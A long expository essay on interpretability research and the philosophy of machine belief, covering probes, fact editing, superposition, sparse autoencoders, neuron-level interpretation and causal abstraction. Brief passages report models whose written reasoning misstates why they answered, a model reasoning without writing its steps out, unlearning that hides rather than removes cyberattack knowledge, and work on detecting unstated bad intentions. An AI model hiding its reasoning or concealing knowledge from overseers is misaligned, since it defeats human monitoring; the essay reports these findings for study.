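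The Othello network has states that are true or false, that affect what it does, and that researchers can change one at a time. That is much of what Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought common sense requires of beliefs. But these states are activations that last only as long as the board position does, so they resemble the judgement that there is a disc on e4 rather than the lasting belief that Paris is in France.

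Probes have other limits as a way of filling a thought log. Each one finds only what a researcher has trained it to find, and training requires knowing the right answers, which is easy for a board game and hard for most topics a language model covers. Probes also detect something like beliefs, and it is unclear how to train one to detect goals. In 2024, Feng and colleagues reduced the first problem. They trained one probe to identify names and another to identify countries. A third matched each person to a country, using the fact that their vectors share values in part of activation space. The first two probes alone could not distinguish a text about Greg in Italy and Maria in France from one about Greg in France and Maria in Italy. Together, the three could list who lived where, though only in a small artificial world of names and countries.

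Goldstein and Levinstein assess this kind of evidence against five philosophical conditions for representation and conclude that language models have robust internal representations. They are much less sure that the models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. They find that models' behaviour in games suggests such dispositions, but consider the data inconclusive.

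### Locating and editing a single fact

Lasting beliefs should be in the weights. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where the language model GPT-J stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs of the model:

1. The model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The researchers record all its activations.
2. They run it again but corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answers "Paris".
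3. They repeat the corrupted run and restore the original activations at a single place, to see how far this brings "Paris" back.

They repeated the third step for every place in the network. Restoring the activations just before the output worked well, as expected. Restoring certain activations in the middle layers also worked well, which suggested that the model retrieves the fact there.

Meng and colleagues then changed the weights in a middle layer so that the model would answer "Rome". The earlier unit that stored two items with weights of 4 and 2 shows the principle. It gives 6 when its inputs are 1 and 1, and 2 when they are 1 and −1. Adding 2 to both weights changes the first output to 10 and leaves the second at 2. The edit adds a multiple of the target input pattern to the weights, so it affects the output for patterns that overlap with the target but not for those at right angles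 to it. For example, the output for inputs of 1 and 0 rises from 4 to 6, which is an unintended change. Meng and colleagues' formula is a more elaborate version that keeps such side effects small for typical inputs.

Chalmers reports that after the edit, the model also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. This resembles the effect of changing a belief, but the change was incomplete. When given "Rome has a tower called", the model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower", because the edit had attached a new output to the pattern for the tower and left the pattern for Rome unchanged. The edit's effect could also depend on the choice of words, since the model handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. A person who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would not have these gaps, so the researchers had edited something closer to a one-way association than to a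 belief.

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found a problem with causal tracing, the first half of the method. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers it picks out. Hase and colleagues found almost no relation between a layer's tracing results and how well edits to that layer worked. They could often change a fact by editing layers where tracing had found little.

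A successful edit shows that changing a layer can change a model's answer, but it doesn't show that the fact was stored there. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a later layer can offset what an earlier one contributed. For example, if a middle layer adds 6 to the score for "Paris", an edit in a later layer can subtract 6 from "Paris" and add 6 to "Rome". The answer changes, although the middle layer still contributes exactly what it did before.

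The same gap between controlling an answer and removing a fact appears in work on unlearning, which tries to make models forget hazardous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that had supposedly forgotten material useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Researchers still can't reliably make a model forget one fact and nothing else, the way Henry can forget where the car keys are.

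### More features than dimensions

Probes and edits examine or change one property at a time. To list everything a model represents, researchers first need to know how it fits so many concepts into so few units. If each of 1,000 neurons stood for one concept, the model could represent at most 1,000. The leading explanation of how it exceeds this limit is superposition, in which a network stores more features than its activation space has dimensions.

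For example, suppose two units store three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are active, their directions add up. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results.

| Active features | Activations of the two units | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
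|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings interfere with each other, since each active feature lowers the other two readings by 0.5. A threshold of 0.25 still gives the right answer when no features, one feature or two features are active. It fails when all three are active, because their directions cancel out and leave the same point as no features. Later layers that receive only these two units therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

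How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is active half the time, independently of the others, all three coincide one time in eight. If each is active one time in a hundred, they coincide one time in a million. Superposition therefore works well for features that are rarely active, as features for most concepts would be, because most concepts are irrelevant to most sentences.

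Features also interfere with each other less in larger spaces. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, a feature active along one random direction typically changes the reading along another by about 0.01, up or down. If a hundred other features are active, their interference mostly cancels, leaving a total of about 0.1, which is small compared with the 1 of an active feature. A space of that size can hold far more than 10,000 directions that barely interfere.

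Superposition would explain why a neuron can seem to have several unrelated meanings, which researchers call polysemanticity. In the plane above, the first unit responds to all three features. But the two ideas are different, as the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues. Suppose a network stores two features in two units, one feature as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). The first unit responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. But the network has no superposition, because it has as many units as features and the features' directions are at right angles.

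### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that overlap in the neurons, a researcher can try to recover the directions. Since 2023 the main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations. It works as follows:

1. Researchers record a layer's activation vectors while the model processes a large amount of text.
2. The autoencoder turns each vector into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths.
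3. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and also penalises using many features.
4. Researchers, or a language model working for them, look at the texts that activate each feature most and suggest what it stands for.

The penalty in the third step is necessary because many combinations of features can rebuild the same vector. With the three directions in the plane, the point (1, 0) can be rebuilt exactly from feature 1 alone at a strength of 1, or from feature 1 at a strength of 2 with features 2 and 3 at 1 each. The strengths add up to 1 in the first combination and 4 in the second, so the autoencoder learns to use the first. That would be wrong if all three features had been active, so the method assumes that the simplest combination is usually the true one.

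In 2024 researchers at Anthropic applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a leading language model. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, with only about a hundred active at a time. One feature became active for text that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it. When the researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the bridge, so the feature passed both the information test and the use test. Other features seemed to stand for Rwanda, neuroscience and sadness.

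Chalmers considers this an impressive way to find concepts, and a possible first step towards a thought log because nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. He also lists its weaknesses. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and Claude itself had done the interpreting. Other bridges could activate the Golden Gate feature. Only just over half of London's boroughs had their own features. One feature was active when Claude flattered people, but a person can be a flatterer without thinking about flattery, so the feature may have reflected a tendency of the model rather than a concept it was using.

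The most important gap is that identifying a model's concepts does not show how it combines them into propositions. A model can form an unlimited number of propositions, so it cannot have a separate feature for each one. A list of features that contains "Australia" and "hot" does not show whether the model is representing the statement that Australia is hot, the denial of that statement or the question of whether it is true. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin similarly proposes that networks encode how features combine as well as which ones are present, and that ordinary sparse autoencoders miss the combinations.

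Enthusiasm for the method faded in 2024 and 2025. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature for "God" that turned out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams' dictionaries for the same model differed, and the dictionaries generally did no better than simpler tools at practical tasks such as detecting lies. The usual summary measures also do not clearly distinguish features a network has learned from features an autoencoder finds in a network with random weights, so good overall scores are not very reassuring.

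### Are features directions?

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both rely on the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active that feature is:

**h** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + *a*ₖ**d**ₖ

Here **h** is the vector, each **d** is the fixed direction of one feature, and each *a* is a single number for that feature's strength. A weaker form requires only that a linear readout can recover each feature. As the XOR network showed, neither form implies that the network computes linearly.

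The hypothesis has had successes. In 2013, researchers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result close to the vector for "queen", as if gender were a direction. Steering, which adds a feature's direction to a model's activations, also often changes the model's behaviour in the way the feature's label suggests, as it did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

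The best-known counterexample is the week. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. They also found evidence that models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Seven equally spaced days are about 51.4 degrees apart, so moving on by two days is a turn of about 103 degrees. A reading along Monday's direction then gives these values:

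| Day | Reading along Monday's direction |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Sunday and Tuesday | 0.62 |
| Saturday and Wednesday | −0.22 |
| Friday and Thursday | −0.90 |

The weak form of the hypothesis holds, because a readout with a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday and similar readouts pick out the other days. The strong form fails, because the days do not behave like seven features that can be active in any combination. Adding the vectors for Monday and Wednesday gives a vector that points exactly at Tuesday and is about 1.25 times as long as Tuesday's own vector. Someone who treated the days as separate features would therefore read "Monday and Wednesday" as a strong "Tuesday". The meaningful unit is the circle, which is two-dimensional and has an order that a list of separate directions cannot capture.

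Other features may need several dimensions too. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, discusses a method that looks for small subspaces instead of single directions. In image models, it found a subspace for rabbits with the ears in one place and the face in another. In a subspace for a walking wolf, the activity moved as the wolf did. A sparse autoencoder could split such a subspace into many separate features. Each might make sense on its own, but the list would not show how they were related.

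For the mapping claim, this means a network can have a definite state for each day of the week even if no unit or independent direction corresponds to that day. The state is a position in a structure, much as O'Brien and Opie suggested for colour experience.

### What a model could report

Many models already write out a chain of thought before they answer. It resembles a thought log, since it consists of propositions in ordinary language and sometimes includes goals and probabilities. Chalmers points out that it may be incomplete and inaccurate. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models' written reasoning often misstated why they had reached an answer. The incompleteness may be getting worse. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

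In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried to read such unwritten steps directly. Their technique, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how small changes in a layer's activations would alter the model's later output, then averages these estimates over many positions in a large body of text. The average is a linear readout that converts activations into words the model is poised to produce, whether or not it produces them.

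With this tool, Gurnee and colleagues found a privileged set of representations that a model can report, deliberately control and use in flexible reasoning. Much more processing happens automatically outside this set. The division resembles the one between conscious and unconscious information in Baars's global workspace theory. Gurnee and colleagues limit their claim to these functions and take no position on whether models have subjective experience. O'Brien and Opie, who reject the workspace theory and deny that a digital simulation has experiences, could accept all of these measurements.

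An improved version of the lens more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that it is still a single linear map at each layer, so at least some of what a model is working out can be read out linearly. But the lens finds words, so Chalmers's distinction between concepts and attitudes still applies. When the lens shows "Rome", we still can't tell whether the model believes that something is in Rome or is considering the idea in order to reject it.

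Being able to report a concept is also different from noticing that it is present. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this by adding the activation pattern for a concept to a Claude model during an unrelated conversation and asking whether it detected an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed and correctly named the concept in about a fifth of trials under the most favourable settings. The researcher knows which concept was added and can therefore check the model's answer. The results show that models have some access to their own states, but that a model's failure to report a state is poor evidence that the state is absent.

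For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to decompose models completely into understandable parts. Lindsey writes that it now prioritizes work that could help with safety soon, such as detecting a model's unstated bad intentions and investigating why a model misbehaved. That work requires reading only the few relevant states at the right time rather than keeping a full log.

### The return to single neurons

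Researchers built most of these tools because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. The standard example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, OpenAI researchers using an automated method judged only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL to be interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

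Nick Cammarata, who started that project and had helped to publicise the cat-and-car neuron, changed his mind in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the neuron responds to a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell. On this account, people saw two unrelated meanings because they were looking for the name of an object rather than a shape.

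Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated features arise from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one feature comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step is reasonable, although the first and last look unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, a network combines features because they rarely occur together, and other combinations would have worked just as well.

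His preliminary figures are for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. About 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

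The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions against comparing the 90 per cent with the earlier 1.7 per cent, since the models and methods were different. A fairer comparison uses the same model. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The neurons have not changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better tools and a looser definition of a single meaning, but nobody has measured how much each contributed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks the looser definition matters a good deal. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures to him.

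Prediction is a stricter test than whether a description sounds right. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested neurons in another Qwen model in several ways:

- They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran. Its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent, so most of the work is done by a few strong activations.
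- They gave a second model a short description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- They replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This recovered 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

The second result is the easiest to achieve, because random text is usually easy to rule out. The third is more impressive, because the activity derived from the description had to be roughly right at each token for the rest of the network to use it. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. *NeuronScope*, a January 2026 system for describing neurons, is likewise based on the view that many neurons are polysemantic and that a single description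 of such a neuron is bound to be vague.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what a neuron contributes instead of what makes it fire. A neuron in a language model adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so it can only push in one direction or its opposite. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both of these seemingly unrelated contexts. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

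They also looked at how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so facts are distributed, but the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Work on grammar suggests that the number of neurons can be manageable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects, and that neurons described the model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders did.

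Ramsey, Stich and Garon meant their argument only for networks that spread information widely and whose individual hidden units stand for nothing in particular. Network A seemed to meet both conditions, and for years so did language models. Language models now seem to meet the first but mostly fail the second. The "John" neuron helps recall two facts, so it is not the belief that John wrote the fourth Gospel. But it makes the same contribution to both, which a person can describe in one word. The concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe are similar, since each helps encode a few related people or places.

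Being able to interpret individual neurons does not guarantee being able to interpret the whole network. According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. This deliberately absurd example raises the same problem as "kill" and "humans", because the meaning of a combination may not be obvious from the meanings of its parts. A defender of the original argument could therefore drop the claim that units are meaningless and argue only that whole propositions have no separate place in the network. The best evidence against that is still the editing of single facts, but the edited model that sent tourists to Rome could not name the tower there.

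## Can a network's states be described in more than one way?

Interpretability tools usually produce one dictionary of features, or one account of how a model reached an answer. Retraining the model or rerunning the tool might have produced a different one. If so, whether a network's states match beliefs or experiences could depend on which trained copy of the network researchers examine and how they describe it.

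### Neurons and algorithms that recur

In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of the language model GPT-2, trained from different random starting weights, to see whether the same neurons appeared in each. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had a counterpart in the other versions that was consistently active on the same text, though those that did usually had a clear meaning. Because the researchers compared single neurons, they would have missed a concept that one version encodes with one neuron and another with three.

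Networks can also solve the same problem in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues studied networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier researchers had found networks that use the Clock algorithm, which places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is the position of 2.

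The Pizza algorithm instead uses the point halfway between the two numbers. For 8 and 6, this midpoint is in the direction of 7. For 1 and 1, it is at 1, on the opposite side of the clock. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair far apart on one circle is closer together on another.

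Zhong and colleagues found that networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as network width and attention strength varied. Many networks contained several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In its exact form, the theorem lets people identify a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, for example, only 2 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. In one Pizza network that adds on a clock with 59 hours, a group of neurons is strongly active for numbers about four apart, which narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates. Other groups have different spacings, and the answer is the candidate that all the groups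 support.

Whether Clock and Pizza networks are in the same states therefore depends partly on how finely we describe those states, as it did for hunger in humans and octopuses. The finer description is still useful because it predicts which sums a circle in a Pizza network will handle worst.

### Do large models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) addressed Laakso and Cottrell's question about colour networks on a far larger scale. They argued that as language models and image models get larger, they match more closely in which items they represent as similar, even though one kind learns from text and the other from pictures. They suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and compared this to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

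In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common measures of similarity make large models look more alike than they are. A layer with thousands of units can vary in so many ways that, over a limited sample of items, some of its activity will match another model's by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This gives 100 chances of a lucky match for two 10-layer models and 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

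Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects using a method that works with any similarity measure. They shuffle the items so that each picture is paired with the wrong caption, then rerun the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They repeat this many times to find a threshold that scores from shuffled data rarely exceed. Only similarity above the threshold counts. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 gives a corrected score of (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

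They applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. A standard measure of overall similarity correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For a measure that considers only each item's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Chance has little effect on this measure, since two unrelated models of any width would share only about 1 per cent of neighbours. More capable models therefore match more closely in which items are near neighbours, but there is little evidence that they match more closely in the distances between items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise finds the link between performance and similarity only with a nearest-neighbour measure.

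Other critics accept the agreement but reject the Platonic reading of it. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the underlying reality that Huh and colleagues describe consists of events, and a representation cannot converge to an event. A map that becomes more accurate does not become more like a city in the way that it can become more like another map.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a state is active when a horse is nearby and also when a cow is nearby on a dark night. The state could mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or mean "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Two models that both confuse cows with horses in the dark would agree perfectly, so comparing them could not show what the state means.

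### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of interpretability would lead researchers to a single explanation when they study just one network. They trained a network to compute XOR and gave it only two hidden layers of three units each, so that they could check the possible explanations exhaustively. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including "*x* or *y*, but not both" and "*x* without *y*, or *y* without *x*".

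One reason for the ambiguity is that a unit's activation is a number, while a logic gate's output is only 0 or 1. Someone has to decide where to divide the numbers. An invented unit that adds up half of each input shows the problem:

| *x* | *y* | Activation | Counted as 1 if above 0.25 | Counted as 1 if above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
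| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit computes OR with the lower dividing line and AND with the higher one. How later units use the activation can rule out some readings, but a great many remain possible.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of their network that could compute XOR on their own. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two algorithms and searched the network for places where changing a value had the same effect as changing the corresponding value in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

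Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers also found 3,209 working circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

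These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. A part that can do the job alone may do little in the intact network. And if a network contains two copies of a gate, explanations that mention different copies do not contradict each other. The conflict between the two algorithms is more serious, because each implies that the network computes different intermediate results.

### Dictionaries that differ from run to run

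Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two of them on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same texts in the same order but different random starting weights. They matched the roughly 32,000 features in one autoencoder one-to-one with those in the other, making the directions agree as closely as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' directions were within about 45 degrees of each other, both for detecting the feature and for rebuilding the activations. This is much closer than chance, since random directions in such a large space are nearly always about 90 degrees apart.

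By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features from the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but many unshared ones also made sense. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest available match in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. Anyone who trained only the second autoencoder might never have learned that the model distinguished those country names.

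Larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs than smaller ones. This is evidence against the idea that the model has more features than any dictionary can hold and each run finds a different part of the true list, because larger dictionaries should then overlap more. Longer training did increase the overlap, and an older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features it uses.

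### When any mapping will do

Both problems arise with fairly restricted methods. A more general problem concerns causal abstraction, a way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In one example task, the network sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One possible algorithm works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers run it on one input and find the activity that supposedly records whether the second pair matches. They then replace that activity with the corresponding activity from another input. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change as the algorithm predicts.

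Networks usually spread such information over many units, so researchers first convert the unit activities into new coordinates, using a reversible function called an alignment map. They transplant one or more of these coordinates and then convert the result back into unit activities. The map is usually a rotation, which is linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if researchers may use any map they like. Every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

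1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as texts and digital images do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers.

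The proof builds the map one layer at a time. A coordinate can take any real number, and there are more real numbers than items on even an endless list. The map can therefore give every activity pattern that occurs a different value on every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole pattern, so anyone with the map could look up the value of any variable in the algorithm from a single coordinate.

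Transplanting a coordinate creates combinations the network never produces on its own. The map can convert each combination into any unused activity pattern, and Sutter and colleagues choose one that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that suitable patterns exist, and there are enough of them for each combination to have its own. The map therefore already contains the correct response to every transplant, and the network only converts the chosen pattern into that response.

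Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps, because the proof does not show that anyone could find one. On the task with two pairs, rotations worked much worse in the third layer of a small network than in the first two, while flexible non-linear maps were nearly perfect in all three. Flexible maps even reached over 80 per cent accuracy on networks that still had their random starting weights.

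They also tested language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Only models with at least 160 million weights learned to do this. Yet by using flexible maps, they could perfectly match an algorithm for the task to untrained models of every size. Such a match cannot explain how a model does the task, because an untrained model can't do it.

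### Putnam's argument about walls

Hilary Putnam used a similar idea in 1988 to argue that every ordinary physical system carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A and B. A wall goes through four physical states in four seconds, because its molecules move. If someone labels the first and third states "A" and the other two "B", then by Putnam's argument the wall has run the program. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives the common reply that the labels are assigned after the fact and that a wall does not produce independent outputs in response to different inputs.

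Chalmers, who later proposed the thought log, gave a more detailed answer. He argued that to implement a computation, a system must have separate parts for the parts of the computation and must behave correctly in circumstances that never arise as well as in those that do. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the theorem about networks is a stronger version of Putnam's argument because its maps respect cause and effect. After each transplant, the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements the algorithm in this minimal sense, but deny that every such implementation explains what the network does.

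### Are linear mappings safe?

The general theorem doesn't apply if researchers use only linear maps, because a rotation can't store the answers itself. That is a good reason to be suspicious of more flexible maps, but it isn't evidence that networks encode everything linearly. Linear probes did badly at reading the colours of discs in the Othello network, for example, and Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. Researchers who use only linear maps could miss real structure like this.

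The restriction to linear maps needs a justification based on how networks work. One possible justification is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can use linearly encoded information immediately. The language model with 410 million weights also provides some evidence. It began to learn the naming task after about 3,000 training steps, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with its performance, whereas the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn it into a formal argument for linear maps.

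Even linear maps can create false matches. Suppose that a layer contains a number *g* for the gender of a sentence's subject, −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and that nothing later in the network uses it. Another number, *n*, makes the verb plural if it is above 0. It is −1 here because both subjects are singular. A researcher could produce a false match as follows:

1. Replace *g* and *n* with their sum and their difference, *g* − *n*. These are −4 and −2 for "the man", and 2 and 4 for "the woman".
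2. Transplant the sum for "the woman" into the sentence about the man. The sum is now 2 and the difference is still −2.
3. Convert back to the original numbers. Now *g* is 0 and *n* is 2, so the verb becomes plural.

The researcher has changed the verb by transplanting something that depends on gender, although the network does not use gender to choose the verb. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used trained linear maps to find this nonsensical connection between gender and the verb in a real language model.

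The same paper describes a more plausible result. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens and get 91. If a model does the same, transplanting the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change its answer to 81. The transplant worked in Llama 3.1 8B using a linear map. But the map combined two directions at right angles to each other. One distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other moved the answer up or down by ten.

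When the researchers removed both directions, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. That drop is slightly larger than removing random directions usually causes, but it is tiny given that nearly half of these sums should need a carry. The test is strong evidence that the model does not use the supposed carry, but not proof, because other parts of the model might have compensated.

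### Is there one right list of beliefs?

The abstract of a 2026 talk, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, applies an older version of this problem to Chalmers's thought log. The philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson argued that people interpret each other by looking for a set of beliefs and meanings that makes sense of what the other person says and does, but more than one set may fit equally well.

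Suppose a model says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. It may have a false belief about the tower, or it may use "Rome" to mean Paris. If it then directs visitors to Charles de Gaulle airport, which is near Paris, the second reading looks better. But an interpreter can keep the first reading by supposing that the model has a false belief about the airport too. If no evidence decides between the readings, there is no single correct thought log, and its entries depend partly on the interpreter. The talk concludes that researchers must either give up this account of belief or find stricter rules for attributing beliefs to AI systems.

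Interpreters with a record of the model's activations have more evidence than Quine or Davidson had. For example, they could check whether "Rome" produces a pattern closer to the one for "Colosseum" or the one for "Louvre". The result would make one reading much less natural, but only if nearby patterns have related meanings. An interpreter who allowed any mapping from activations to meanings could still defend either reading.

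### Choosing between descriptions

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic response that requires only that an explanation help people predict and control a network. Several descriptions can then be acceptable, but some are better than others. Geiger and colleagues give the most weight to how well a description predicts behavior in new situations. For example, if a child solves the task with two pairs by comparing whether each pair matches, the child should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the objects.

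A map that only stores answers does not work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map was nearly perfect on sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that were not in its training data. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped researchers predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as price comparisons in Turkish lira.

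Interventions can also separate good descriptions from bad ones. If a description correctly identifies where a model represents a carry, removing that representation should make the model worse at sums that need one. If a method finds an algorithm just as easily in an untrained network, it has not found something the trained network learned. Researchers can run these checks without assuming that every representation is linear.

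Two descriptions can both pass every possible test. For example, physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics and get identical predictions. If two descriptions of a network are related in this way, people can use whichever is more convenient. The choice matters much more when two descriptions give the same predictions for every input tried so far but different predictions for the next one.
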